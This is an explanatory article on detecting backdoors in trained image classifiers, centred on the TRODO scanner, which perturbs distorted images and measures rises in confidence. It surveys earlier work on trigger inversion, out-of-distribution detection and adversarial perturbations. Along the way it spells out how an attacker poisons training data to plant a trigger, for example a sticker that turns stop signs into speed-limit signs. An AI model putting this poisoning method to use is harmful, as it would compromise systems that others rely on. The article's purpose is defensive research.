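# Detecting backdoors in image classifiers with transformed images as out-of-distribution samples

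## What does it mean to scan a trained classifier for a backdoor?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as types of traffic sign. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes the classifier give an output an attacker chose in advance when the input contains a particular alteration, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the classifier works as its owner expects. Model scanning means deciding whether a trained model contains a backdoor without knowing the trigger, preferably before anyone uses the model.

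Some scanners search the network's weights for statistical oddities, and others try to reconstruct the trigger. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) presents a different kind of scanner, TRODO, which distorts ordinary images until they belong to no class, then measures how easily a slight further change makes the model confident about them.

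### From an image to class probabilities

A classifier passes the pixel values of an image through many layers of arithmetic. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit, and a larger logit means stronger support for that class. Logits can take any value, including negative ones, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities. For k classes with logits z₁ to zₖ, the probability of class i is

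pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph a logit of 3 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "yield". The exponentials of these logits are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network classifies the photograph as "stop", and the highest probability, 0.844, is a measure of its confidence called the maximum softmax probability. Mirzaei and colleagues use it as an ID-score (ID stands for in-distribution).

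An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the clean training images, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. For a traffic-sign model, a new photograph of a stop sign is ID and a photograph of a fish is OOD. Softmax has no output for "none of these", so the class probabilities for the fish must still add up to 1. But a well-trained network tends to give unfamiliar images logits that are closer together. If the fish receives logits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, its highest probability is only 0.37, barely above the minimum of one third for three classes. A high ID-score therefore suggests a familiar kind of image. It is less reliable evidence for near-OOD images, which share visual features with the training set, than for far-OOD images, which do not.

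### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Training a large network is expensive, so many users outsource this to a cloud service or start from a model that somebody else trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that an attacker can give such a network a backdoor, so that it performs well on the user's own validation images but misbehaves on inputs the attacker chooses. The paper demonstrated this first with handwritten digits and then with US traffic signs. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, 2020) describes an alarming traffic-sign example, in which a self-driving car's network classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever a certain sticker is on it.

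To plant such a backdoor, the attacker picks the sticker and a target class, here "speed limit". The attacker pastes the sticker onto some of the training images, changes their labels to "speed limit" and trains the network on the mixture as usual. The sticker is the only feature that reliably appears with the new label in the altered images, so the network learns to associate the two. The network learns to recognise signs normally from the remaining images, which keep their correct labels.

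Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), repeated the attack on a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. Their trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner, about 1.6% of the image. The backdoored network assigned 97.40% of the stamped test images to the target class. Its accuracy on clean test images was 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for a network trained without poison. A buyer who checks accuracy would have to notice a gap of 0.32 percentage points, normally without a clean version of the network for comparison.

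The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker alters. Wang and colleagues used between 10% and 20%, and Mirzaei and colleagues used 10% in their main tests, but an attacker can succeed with far less. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A patch trigger worked on every test image, and clean accuracy was 94.7%, the same as for their benign model.

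Attackers also choose a label mapping, the rule for which class a triggered image receives. In an all-to-one mapping, every triggered image goes to a single target class. In an all-to-all mapping, each source class has its own target, so one sticker might turn "stop" into "speed limit" and "speed limit" into "yield". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes a narrower mapping in which the trigger works on only one source class. To create such triggers, the programme's engineers also put the trigger on images of other classes and left those labels correct, so the network had to learn the combination of trigger and class.

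The sticker is the simplest kind of trigger. Mirzaei and colleagues tested their scanner on eight attacks, which fall into seven families.

| Trigger family | What the attacker does to an image | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Replaces a few pixels with a small fixed pattern | BadNet |
| Blended image | Mixes in a second picture at low intensity | Blended |
| Sinusoid | Adds a faint wave pattern and leaves the label unchanged | SIG |
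| Warping | Bends the geometry of the image very slightly | WaNet |
| Colour shift | Alters the distribution of colours | Color |
| Quantisation | Reduces the number of values that pixels can take | BPP |
| Sample-specific pattern | Generates a different pattern for each image | SSBA, Input-aware |

A subtler trigger can require a higher poisoning rate. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, Tajalli and colleagues measured 94% attack success for the patch trigger and less than 5% for the quantisation trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. At 5% poisoning, the quantisation trigger reached 98%.

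### The defender's position

The defender receives a trained model from a vendor or a public repository and usually cannot inspect its training data. Mirzaei and colleagues assume the defender has white-box access, meaning they can read every weight and compute how the output responds to any change in the input. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class or the type of attack, and may have only a small set of clean images from the training distribution, or none.

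There are too many possible triggers to test one by one. A colour patch of 4 by 4 pixels contains 48 numbers, each with 256 possible values, which makes more than 10¹¹⁵ patterns for a single position in the image. A scanner therefore has to find some indirect trace that the backdoor leaves in the model.

Scanning differs from removing a backdoor and from filtering inputs, where the defender accepts the model and checks each incoming image for a trigger while the system runs. To remove a backdoor from their traffic-sign model, Wang and colleagues briefly trained it on images with a reconstructed trigger and the correct labels. Attack success fell from 97.40% to 0.14%, but clean accuracy also fell from 96.51% to 92.91%. Reese and colleagues consider some loss of accuracy unavoidable and complete removal an unsolved problem. Applying removal to every model as a precaution would therefore make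 clean models less accurate without any benefit, which is a good reason to scan first.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that someone computes to shift a network's output. Standard training leaves even networks without a backdoor vulnerable to it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a common way to compute one. Despite its name, the version that matters here climbs. The gradient of some quantity J shows, for each pixel, whether a higher or lower value would increase J. PGD moves every pixel a small step α in the helpful direction, and if the total change now exceeds a limit, it pulls the image back to the nearest point within that limit. It then repeats the procedure, often about ten times:

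xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and Π is the projection that pulls an image back within the perturbation budget ε, which may limit the change to any one pixel or the overall size of the change. An attacker who wants to cause a mistake sets J to the network's error on the correct class. A scanner can use the same procedure with the ID-score as J.

Adversarial training is the usual defence against small perturbations. The developer perturbs the training images with PGD and trains the network to label them correctly, so that small changes have much less effect. An attacker who does this on poisoned data can produce a network that resists small perturbations of familiar images but still responds to the trigger. Many scanners depend on small perturbations having an unusually large effect in backdoored models, so Mirzaei and colleagues test every configuration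 with both standard and adversarial training.

Triggers and adversarial perturbations are easy to confuse. According to Wang and colleagues, an adversarial perturbation works on one image and usually fails on others, whereas a trigger works on arbitrary images because somebody trained the network to respond to it. However, some adversarial perturbations also work across many images. Reese and colleagues report that this overlap, together with ordinary misclassifications, made false alarms a major issue throughout TrojAI. In response, the programme's engineers made their test models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial perturbations as they reasonably could.

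### How to score a scanner

A scanner's accuracy is the share of models that it correctly labels as backdoored or clean. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. For each combination of dataset and label mapping, Mirzaei and colleagues use 160 clean models and 160 backdoored ones, 20 for each attack. A scanner that labels every model clean would be right about 160 of the 320 and score 50%, so a score of 60% is only slightly better than detecting nothing. A scanner that flags 8 of the clean models (a false-positive rate of 5%) and catches 140 of the backdoored ones scores 91%.

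Balanced sets of backdoored and clean models make scanners easy to compare, but they are a poor guide to how much to trust an alarm in practice. Suppose one in a hundred models in a repository has a backdoor. In a batch of 1,000, a scanner that catches 90% of backdoored models and has a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 9 backdoored models and about 50 clean ones, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false.

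Accuracy also depends on where the defender puts the threshold between "clean" and "backdoored". TrojAI eventually settled on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 means the scores separate backdoored models from clean ones perfectly.

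### Trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse, a scanner that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is the classic example of trigger inversion, in which the defender works backwards from the model to the trigger. It assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut to its target class. Getting the model to classify arbitrary traffic signs as "yield" should normally take a large change to each image. But if "speed limit" is the target class of a backdoor, a change no bigger than the sticker is enough to get any sign classified as "speed limit".

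The defender begins by treating one class as the suspected target and searches for a single small pattern that moves clean images of all other classes into it. Two arrays describe the pattern. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, which sets how far the pattern covers the original, and Δ holds the pattern's colours. A stamped image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

An optimiser then adjusts m and Δ to minimise the classification error with respect to the suspected target plus λ|m|, where |m| is the sum of the mask values. The λ|m| term penalises large patterns. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the pattern still succeeds on more than 99% of the clean images.

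Repeating the search for every class yields one candidate trigger per class, and the scanner then looks for one that is abnormally small. It computes an anomaly index for each candidate by dividing the distance between its mask size and the median by a robust estimate of the spread. If a candidate's mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, the scanner marks the class as a backdoor target. In the traffic-sign model, the true trigger had a mask size of 16 and the reconstructed one 14.71. All six backdoored models in the study had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2.

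Those models had one target class each and a trigger that looked the same on every image. Wang and colleagues also tested some harder cases. On traffic signs, the test failed once the square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, because the reconstructed trigger was then no smaller than the candidates for untargeted classes. It also became unreliable when separate triggers targeted more than 8 of the 43 classes. The searches still recovered the triggers, but small masks were too common to stand out. A full scan can also be slow, taking 5.2 hours for a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes.

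Triggers that vary by image are hard for the 2019 method to find because its optimiser looks for one mask and one pattern that work on all images. An attack such as Input-aware has no such common pattern. Warping causes a related difficulty, because the same bend changes different pixels in different pictures. Later inversion methods relax the assumption of a common mask and pattern, so the 2019 method's weaknesses do not discredit trigger inversion as a whole. Reese and colleagues describe one later method, FeatureRE, which searches the network's internal features as well as pixels and reached 93% detection accuracy in tests that included warping triggers. They judge trigger inversion to be arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, where the best inversion entries scored AUCs between 0.86 and 0.93 on image classifiers.

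In an all-to-all mapping, one trigger sends each source class to a different class, so no small pattern carries all images into the same class. Every class can also be a target, which leaves the outlier test without a majority of untargeted classes to compare against. Mirzaei and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their own test models and report an average accuracy of 55.0% for all-to-one attacks and 23.1% for all-to-all attacks. The second figure is odd because they set Neural Cleanse to a false-positive rate of 5%, and at that rate even a scanner that misses every backdoor should score 47.5% on a balanced set. To score 23.1%, it must have flagged more than half of the clean models. The result fits the argument that the method fails without a single target class, but it isn't a reliable measure of how badly the method fails.

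## How can a distorted image stand in for an out-of-distribution one?

A scanner that starts from out-of-distribution (OOD) images needs pictures unlike those the suspect model was trained on. Collecting them can be difficult because the defender may not know exactly what the training set contained, and a collection that suits a traffic-sign model may be useless for a face-recognition model. Mirzaei and colleagues instead make OOD images by distorting ordinary pictures, preferably from the model's training distribution.

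### Augmentation that keeps the label, and distortion that destroys it

Developers routinely create extra training examples by flipping, cropping or recolouring existing images and keeping their labels, a practice called data augmentation. A truck flipped from left to right is still a truck, so the network can train on both versions. Data augmentation only works if the alteration is mild.

A hard transformation is meant to destroy whatever makes an image a member of its class. If someone cuts a photograph of a truck into quarters and shuffles them, the result still contains wheels, paint and tarmac, but it no longer shows a truck. Such an image can serve as a proxy OOD sample, used in place of a naturally occurring one.

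Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021) showed how much it matters to tell the two apart in *Negative Data Augmentation*. They trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 alongside a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the generator's fakes from real photographs. They added altered photographs either to the real images or to the fakes. They scored the generator with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images by the features a pretrained network extracts from them. A lower FID means the generated images are closer to real ones.

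Without any altered photographs, the FID was 18.64. Adding flipped photographs to the real images improved it to 16.65, but adding them to the fakes worsened it to 124.32. A flipped photograph is still plausible, so a discriminator that learns to reject it steers the generator away from plausible images. Photographs with their quarters shuffled had the opposite effect, raising the FID to 98.09 when Sinha and colleagues counted them as real and lowering it to 12.61 when they counted them as fake.

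To make an image OOD, a hard transformation has to take it out of all the model's classes. Changing the image's correct label isn't enough. For example, flipping a "keep right" sign horizontally produces a "keep left" sign, so the original label is now wrong but the image is still in-distribution.

### Elastic distortion, rotation and CutPaste

Mirzaei and colleagues use three hard transformations. Elastic distortion moves each pixel a little. The software draws a random horizontal and a random vertical shift for every position, smooths the shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together, and redraws the image:

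x′(u, v) = x(u + a · d₁(u, v), v + a · d₂(u, v))

Here u and v are the pixel's coordinates, d₁ and d₂ are the smoothed random shifts, and a sets the strength. The distortion makes straight edges wavy and circles lumpy, but it preserves colours and fine textures, and parts that touched mostly still touch. At low strength the picture looks as if it were printed on crumpled paper, and at high strength its shapes are unrecognisable.

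Rotation turns the whole picture by a random angle. It preserves the shapes, colours and textures, and the distances between parts. Unless the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees, rotation leaves empty corners, which the software has to fill with black or copied pixels.

CutPaste damages one part of an image and leaves the rest unchanged. Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *CutPaste* to find defects in manufactured goods. It cuts out a small rectangle of random size and proportions, may rotate it or alter its colours, and pastes it back at a random position. The patch usually fits in well because it has the same kind of texture as its surroundings, but lines stop abruptly at its edges, and it may cover the part of the image that identifies the object.

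The scanner may not use exactly this operation. Mirzaei and colleagues write "cutpaste" but cite Simple Copy-Paste, a 2021 method by Ghiasi and colleagues that copies whole objects from one picture into another. They also give no angles, patch sizes or distortion strengths, so readers can't tell from the written description how much the hard transformations change an image.

### The generator G

Mirzaei and colleagues combine the transformations in a procedure they call G. It starts from a set of k transformations, with k = 3 "as a rule of thumb". For each image x, G puts the transformations in a random order and applies all of them in turn, each to the result of the one before. If the order is i, j, l, then

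G(x) = Tₗ(Tⱼ(Tᵢ(x)))

Every image therefore undergoes elastic distortion, rotation and CutPaste, and each source image yields one proxy OOD sample.

If the defender has some clean training images, G distorts those. Otherwise it distorts photographs from another dataset, Tiny ImageNet. These also need distorting because Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have some subjects in common. An undistorted Tiny ImageNet photograph of a dog could be in-distribution for a CIFAR-10 model.

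Suppose G receives a photograph of a stop sign in front of some trees and draws the order rotation, CutPaste, elastic distortion. Rotation by 140 degrees turns the lettering almost upside down and puts the pole above the sign. The outline hardly changes, because an octagon looks the same after every 45-degree turn. CutPaste then copies a rectangle of leaves over the middle of the sign and hides two of the letters. Finally, elastic distortion bends the outline, the edges of the patch and the remaining letters. The picture still has the red paint, white strokes and foliage of a typical training image, but no legible sign.

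Mirzaei and colleagues assume that a clean model's ID-score for such an image is close to the minimum, which is about 0.023 for a model with 43 traffic-sign classes.

The order of the transformations matters mainly for the patch. If CutPaste comes last, the patch is a crisp, upright rectangle on a distorted image, but if it comes first, the patch is rotated and warped with the rest of the image. Swapping rotation and elastic distortion has little effect because the random shifts have no preferred direction. The six possible orders therefore produce only about four visibly different kinds of image, and most of the variety comes from the random angles, shifts and patch positions.

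This variety is useful because a single fixed distortion leaves the same mark on every image, which a network can learn to recognise. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) added noise to images and trained a classifier to treat the results as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and did not improve at detecting new kinds of OOD images.

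In a scan, the suspect model normally hasn't been trained on the distorted images, so memorisation is a danger only if the attacker expects the scan. An attacker who knew that every proxy sample was a photograph rotated by 90 degrees could train the backdoored model to show no sign of the backdoor on such photographs. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that random transformations make this harder. Randomness also helps when a model without a backdoor responds oddly to one distortion, because the signature is averaged over many.

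However, a mixture of distortions can work less well than a single one. Sinha and colleagues also trained their generator with a mixture and got an FID of 16.24, which was better than using no distortions but worse than using shuffled quarters alone.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD images

Mirzaei and colleagues illustrate near-OOD and far-OOD images with a model trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are vehicles and animals. A photograph of a fish is near-OOD because it has the natural colours and animal textures of the training images but belongs to none of the classes. A white-on-black handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset is far-OOD.

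Datasets can be out of distribution to different degrees. Mirzaei and colleagues also use FID to measure the distance between datasets, and they report 72 between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, compared with 145 between CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing.

They prefer near-OOD images because a small perturbation raises their ID-score more, especially in a model with blind spots. A distorted training image should count as near-OOD because almost all of its content comes from the training set. According to Sinha and colleagues, the common type of image network they used is good at processing local features, such as texture, but not necessarily the overall arrangement. They therefore recommend distortions that keep the local features and break the arrangement. Pure noise is also OOD, but it is too far from any photograph to help much in finding where the training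 distribution ends. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, images with added Gaussian noise were almost no use as fakes, with an FID of 18.72 compared with 18.64 when no such fakes were used.

*Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) contains a similar argument about another kind of image model. The model learned more from examples close to the training data, which were harder to distinguish from that data. Examples very far from it did not help the model recognise other OOD images.

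But images close to the training data are also more likely to have a high ID-score before any perturbation. Hendrycks and colleagues measured how well the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier separates in-distribution images from OOD ones. The AUC was 0.947 for Gaussian noise but only 0.879 for CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs with different classes. If an image's ID-score starts high, it has less room to rise, so proxy samples can be too close to the training data as well as too far from it.

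Images far from the training data don't always get a low score either. A Tiny ImageNet classifier in the same study was usually more confident about Gaussian noise than about its test photographs, with an AUC of 0.337. The assumption that a clean model's ID-score for OOD images starts near the minimum is therefore only approximate, and the defender should check it for each model and type of image.

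### How novelty detection came to use distorted images

The idea of using distorted images as OOD samples comes from novelty detection, which aims to recognise inputs unlike the training data. Outlier exposure, a method by Hendrycks and colleagues, trains a classifier to give every class the same probability for photographs from an unrelated collection. For CIFAR-10, this raised the average AUC for detecting new OOD datasets from 0.893 to 0.978.

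Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that real and varied photographs work better than synthetic outliers. In a separate comparison, outliers from an image generator raised the AUC from 0.881 to only 0.896, while further training with real photographs brought it to 0.972. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless tuned their settings using distorted training images, which they treated as out-of-distribution. They cut images into 16 pieces and shuffled the pieces, inverted the colours, shifted the colour channels, or averaged two images.

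In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) trained a network on distorted images using contrastive learning, which teaches the network to give similar internal representations to altered versions of one image and different representations to different images. Rotation was known to be a bad alteration to use, because it sometimes made the network worse at distinguishing classes. Tack and colleagues found it useful to teach the network instead that a rotated image is different from the original. They call rotation and other alterations used in this way "shifting transformations".

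They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by training on images of one class and detecting images of the other nine. Without any of the transformations below, the average AUC was 0.879. The table shows the average AUC after adding each transformation, first as another version of the same image and then as a negative, an example that the network must keep apart from the original. It also shows each transformation's "OOD-ness", the AUC with which a network trained with basic contrastive learning separates distorted images from undistorted ones.

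| Transformation | OOD-ness | AUC, same image | AUC, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.852 | 0.765 | 0.943 |
| Shuffled pieces | 0.838 | 0.731 | 0.907 |
| Cutout (blanked rectangle) | 0.795 | 0.843 | 0.885 |
| Blur | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.892 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.744 | 0.855 | 0.893 |
| Sobel filter (edges only) | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0.883 |

Rotation and shuffling had the highest OOD-ness and were the best negatives. Among the other four transformations, OOD-ness did not reliably predict how useful each was as a negative. Cutout had higher OOD-ness than blur and noise but was slightly less useful.

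Two papers from 2021 took the idea further. Sinha and colleagues turned it into a general principle and used distorted images to train image generators and image and video classifiers. The gains in novelty detection were modest. After training with images whose quarters had been shuffled, the discriminator's average AUC on five unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.57 to 0.63, although it fell from 0.75 to 0.61 on photographs of house numbers.

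In the other paper, Li and colleagues looked for scratches, cracks and similar defects. They trained one network to distinguish normal images from CutPaste images and another to recognise rotations. The first network's features detected real defects with an average AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.731 for the second. The pasted patches didn't look much like real defects, and the network's internal representations of the two hardly overlapped. This suggests that proxy samples in general don't have to resemble the anomalies they stand in for.

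*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) covers CSI alongside other novelty detectors. Its authors include Hendrycks as well as Mirzaei, Rohban and Sabokrou, who therefore already knew the idea when they later worked on the backdoor scanner. Mirzaei's next scanner, *DISTIL* (2025), uses an image generator to produce candidate triggers instead of relying on distorted photographs.

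The earlier methods all train a network on distorted images, whereas the scanner feeds them to a finished model that has usually never been trained on any. Success in novelty detection shows that a network can learn to distinguish distorted images from normal ones, but not that an ordinary classifier already does so, and some evidence suggests it may not. Before Sinha and colleagues trained their discriminator on shuffled images, it typically gave about the same output for a real photograph and its shuffled version. That discriminator was not a classifier with an ID-score, so the result doesn't refute the scanner's assumption, but it is a good reason to test it.

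### Distorted images that are still in-distribution

Handwritten digits are an awkward case because some are still readable upside down. A 6 becomes a 9, and a 0 or an 8 looks much the same. If G draws angles uniformly from the full circle and a digit is legible within 15 degrees of upright or upside down, one in six rotations of a 6 produces a readable 6 or 9.

The other two transformations may not help much. Gentle elastic distortion imitates differences in handwriting, and researchers have long used it to augment digit images. CutPaste may copy one patch of black background onto another, which leaves the image unchanged.

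Traffic signs cause similar problems. The German "no vehicles" sign is a white disc with a red border, so it looks the same at any rotation. Three other classes in the German dataset show a straight white arrow on a blue disc, pointing up for "ahead only" and diagonally downwards for "keep right" and "keep left". Rotating any of these three signs by a suitable angle turns it into either of the others. Rotation would also tilt the pole and the background, but closely cropped training images may show little of either.

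Rotation is also ineffective for objects without a usual orientation. Li and colleagues give the example of screws, which already lie at various angles in their defect dataset. Satellite images and microscope slides may have no correct way up either.

A texture image can stay in distribution after rotation or CutPaste. Tack and colleagues found that rotation didn't shift one collection of texture photographs out of distribution, and that using the rotated images as negatives made their detector worse. Gaussian noise worked better. CutPaste moves a piece of wool to another place in a picture of wool, and the result is still a picture of wool. A factory inspector would be right to call it abnormal, but there is no reason to expect a classifier that only distinguishes wool from linen to become less confident. For the scanner, an image is OOD only if it lacks the features that this particular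 model uses to recognise its classes.

The way a model was trained could also change the result of a scan, even if the model has no backdoor. If the developer used random rotations as augmentation, rotated images are in-distribution for that model, and their ID-score may be high from the start. Cutout is a common way to improve a classifier's accuracy, but Sinha and colleagues used a version of it to make OOD images. Outlier exposure has the opposite effect, because it trains a model to give unfamiliar images a low ID-score.

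Applying three transformations to every image gives some protection. If each left the class intact in 20% of images, and these failures were independent, all three would fail in only 0.8%. In the hard cases, however, the failures are not independent. A plain background or a uniform texture can make several transformations fail at once, and so can training augmentation that included the same distortions. A few failures shouldn't matter much, since the signature is an average over many images, but a dataset in which most distorted images are still recognisable would be a more serious problem.

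### How to check that the samples are OOD

The OOD-ness test of Tack and colleagues gives the defender one way to check. It requires a separate network trained with contrastive learning on clean images. If z(x) is that network's representation of image x, and x₁, x₂ and so on are its training images, the score is

s(x) = max over m of sim(z(xₘ), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖

The score has two factors, the similarity to the closest training image and the length of the representation, which tends to be greater for familiar images. The defender computes the score for clean and distorted images and calculates the AUC. A value near 0.5 means the distortion has made no detectable difference. A value of 1.0 isn't necessarily ideal, because pure noise might achieve it too, and Tack and colleagues want images that are "'nearby' but 'not-too-nearby'".

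The AUC describes a transformation as a whole, but the score can also help sort individual images. The defender could discard every distorted image that scores as high as a typical clean one, which should catch many of the upside-down sixes. However, training the separate network requires many clean images, so a defender who has few or none can't use this test.

A simpler check is to run the distorted images through a clean classifier for the same classes. Its ID-scores for them should be low, ideally not far above one divided by the number of classes. The defender shouldn't use the suspect model for this check, because high confidence about OOD images may be a symptom of the backdoor. Discarding the images it is confident about could therefore remove evidence of the backdoor.

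The easiest test is to show a person some of the distorted images with the list of classes and the option "none of these". The defender needs to know the classes but doesn't need any training data. If people can still name the class of many images, the defender can distort the images more strongly, leave out symmetrical classes, or switch to a transformation that suits the data better, such as noise for textures. A person can't tell which distortions the developer used in training, so the defender should also ask for the training recipe.

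## Why would a backdoored model react differently to these images?

The scanner computes a signature, the average rise in ID-score when the defender adversarially perturbs the distorted images that serve as proxy OOD samples. Mirzaei and colleagues expect backdoored models to have larger signatures. They argue that a model trained on poisoned data overfits the trigger, which leaves it with blind spots, regions of input space where it treats OOD images as ID. A small perturbation can push a distorted image towards a blind spot and raise its ID-score. On this account, a clean model has fewer blind spots, so the same perturbation has less effect.

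### Overfitting the trigger

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training data, which usually makes it worse on new data. In benign overfitting, a model fits even the noise in its training data but can still do well on new data. Mirzaei and colleagues liken a backdoored model to this case because it has learned an odd rule, such as "any sign with this sticker is a speed-limit sign", but still classifies clean images well. As evidence, they report that backdoored models were slightly less accurate on clean images than clean models were, for every attack they tested.

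Other measurements don't consistently show such a drop. In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2021) built a collection of more than 3,000 clean and backdoored models, and the two kinds had almost the same average accuracy on clean images. Tajalli and colleagues found that the difference depends on the attack. The table shows clean accuracy in per cent, with a poisoning rate of 5% for the backdoored models. The DFST attack requires more control over training than ordinary data poisoning.

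| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 94.7 | 73.3 | 59.2 | 87.7 |
| Patch trigger (BadNet) | 94.5 | 72.9 | 58.4 | 88.3 |
| Warping trigger (WaNet) | 93.4 | 66.8 | 57.9 | 86.6 |
| DFST | 95.0 | 73.6 | 59.2 | 88.7 |

The warping attack lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, but the DFST models are at least as accurate as the clean ones on all four datasets.

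"Overfitting" is also an odd word for this behaviour. Backdoors often work on nearly every test image, so the model has learned a rule that generalises very well. A model that had only memorised its poisoned training images would not respond to the trigger on new ones. The scanner's argument does not depend on overfitting, as long as the model responds strongly to the trigger and mostly ignores the rest of the image.

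DFBA, an attack in the study by Tajalli and colleagues, separates the two explanations because it uses no poisoned training images. The attacker instead edits a trained network so that a single channel (an internal feature detector) in each layer carries the backdoor. The attack succeeded on every triggered image in all four datasets, even though the network had no poisoned examples to overfit. Mirzaei and colleagues did not include an attack of this kind, so their results don't show whether the signature would reveal it.

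### Putting a known trigger on noise

To show that blind spots exist, Mirzaei and colleagues took models backdoored by various attacks and added each model's own trigger to OOD images, including Gaussian noise. This experiment requires knowing the trigger. The ID-scores rose well above those of a clean classifier, meaning that even pure noise scored as a familiar kind of image when it carried the trigger.

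A backdoored model could plausibly react differently because of how the attacker poisons its training data. In an all-to-one attack, every image with the sticker is labeled "speed limit", whatever the background, so the network can learn to give the sticker a large influence on the "speed limit" logit and ignore everything else. The sticker would then raise that logit even against a background of noise.

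The effect is easier to see on OOD images because their ID-scores start lower and can rise further. Suppose the sticker adds 5 to the "speed limit" logit. An OOD image with logits of 0.2 for "stop", 0.1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "yield" has an ID-score of 0.37, which the sticker raises to 0.99. A clear photograph of a stop sign, with logits of 3, 1 and 0, starts at 0.84 and rises only to 0.95. The sticker changes the predicted class in both cases.

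According to Mirzaei and colleagues, the rise doesn't depend on the trigger pattern. A patch looks the same on noise as on a photograph, so this is plausible for patch triggers. It is more surprising for warping triggers, because noise still looks like noise after it is warped.

The effect should also be weaker for some label mappings. If the trigger works on only one source class, the network has learned to ignore it on other images, which may include noise. In an all-to-all attack, the target label depends on the image's original class, and a noise image doesn't have one.

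### From triggers to small perturbations

A defender doesn't know the trigger and has to rely on the perturbation to find a blind spot. Mirzaei and colleagues write that the perturbation would ideally regenerate the trigger, but their budget is too small for this to happen literally. The budget for their main network is 0.0483, measured by their definition as the Euclidean length of the change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a sticker that changes 16 colour pixels by half that range makes a change of length 3.5, about 70 times the budget. The perturbation can only move the image slightly in the direction of such a trigger, so the scan depends on that direction being unusually effective.

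There is good evidence that a backdoored model's errors lean toward the attacker's target class, at least for ordinary images. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, perturbed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to make a classifier get them wrong, without aiming for any particular class. In a clean model, the wrong answers were spread evenly over the other nine classes, about 11% each. In models with a warping backdoor, more than 40% of the perturbed images were classified as the target class, whichever class the attacker had chosen. The most common wrong answer also matched the target for blended and sinusoidal triggers, for traffic signs and for all-to-all mappings. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, extended the result to ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000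 classes.

Mu and colleagues also compared the perturbed images with triggered ones using features from the network's last convolutional layer. For the warping attack, the average distance to the triggered images was 48.13 when they computed the perturbations on a clean model and 15.85 when they used the backdoored one. For the Input-aware attack, the distances were 40.42 and 28.66. These differences are weaker evidence than they look, because the network's class decision depends directly on these features. Two images that it assigns to the same class will therefore tend to have similar features, whatever the cause.

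The repair experiment by Mu and colleagues is more convincing. They took a Tiny ImageNet model with a patch backdoor, adversarially perturbed some clean images against it, and briefly retrained it, first on the perturbed images with their correct labels and then on the clean originals. Attack success fell from 99.89% to 1.65%, whereas retraining on clean images alone left it at 99.26%. If the perturbations had nothing in common with the trigger, teaching the network to ignore them should not have removed the backdoor. However, Mu and colleagues chose the perturbation settings separately for each type of attack, which a defender scanning an unknown model can't do.

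Two other groups found related effects. Edraki and colleagues report that a backdoor creates a dominant direction, so that moving many different images the same way makes the model misclassify them, whereas in a clean model different images need different perturbations. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) has pictures of the effect in classifiers that distinguish pandas from aeroplanes and have a patch backdoor with "aeroplane" as its target. After a procedure that made the classifiers more robust, most adversarial perturbations of panda photographs contained visible traces of the patch.

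Mu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for linear classifiers. If δ is the adversarial perturbation, P the trigger pattern and δ_P the part of δ that points along P, they show that

|δ_P| / |δ| ≥ aℓ|P|² / √(a²ℓ²|P|⁴ + (ℓ|P|² + b)²)

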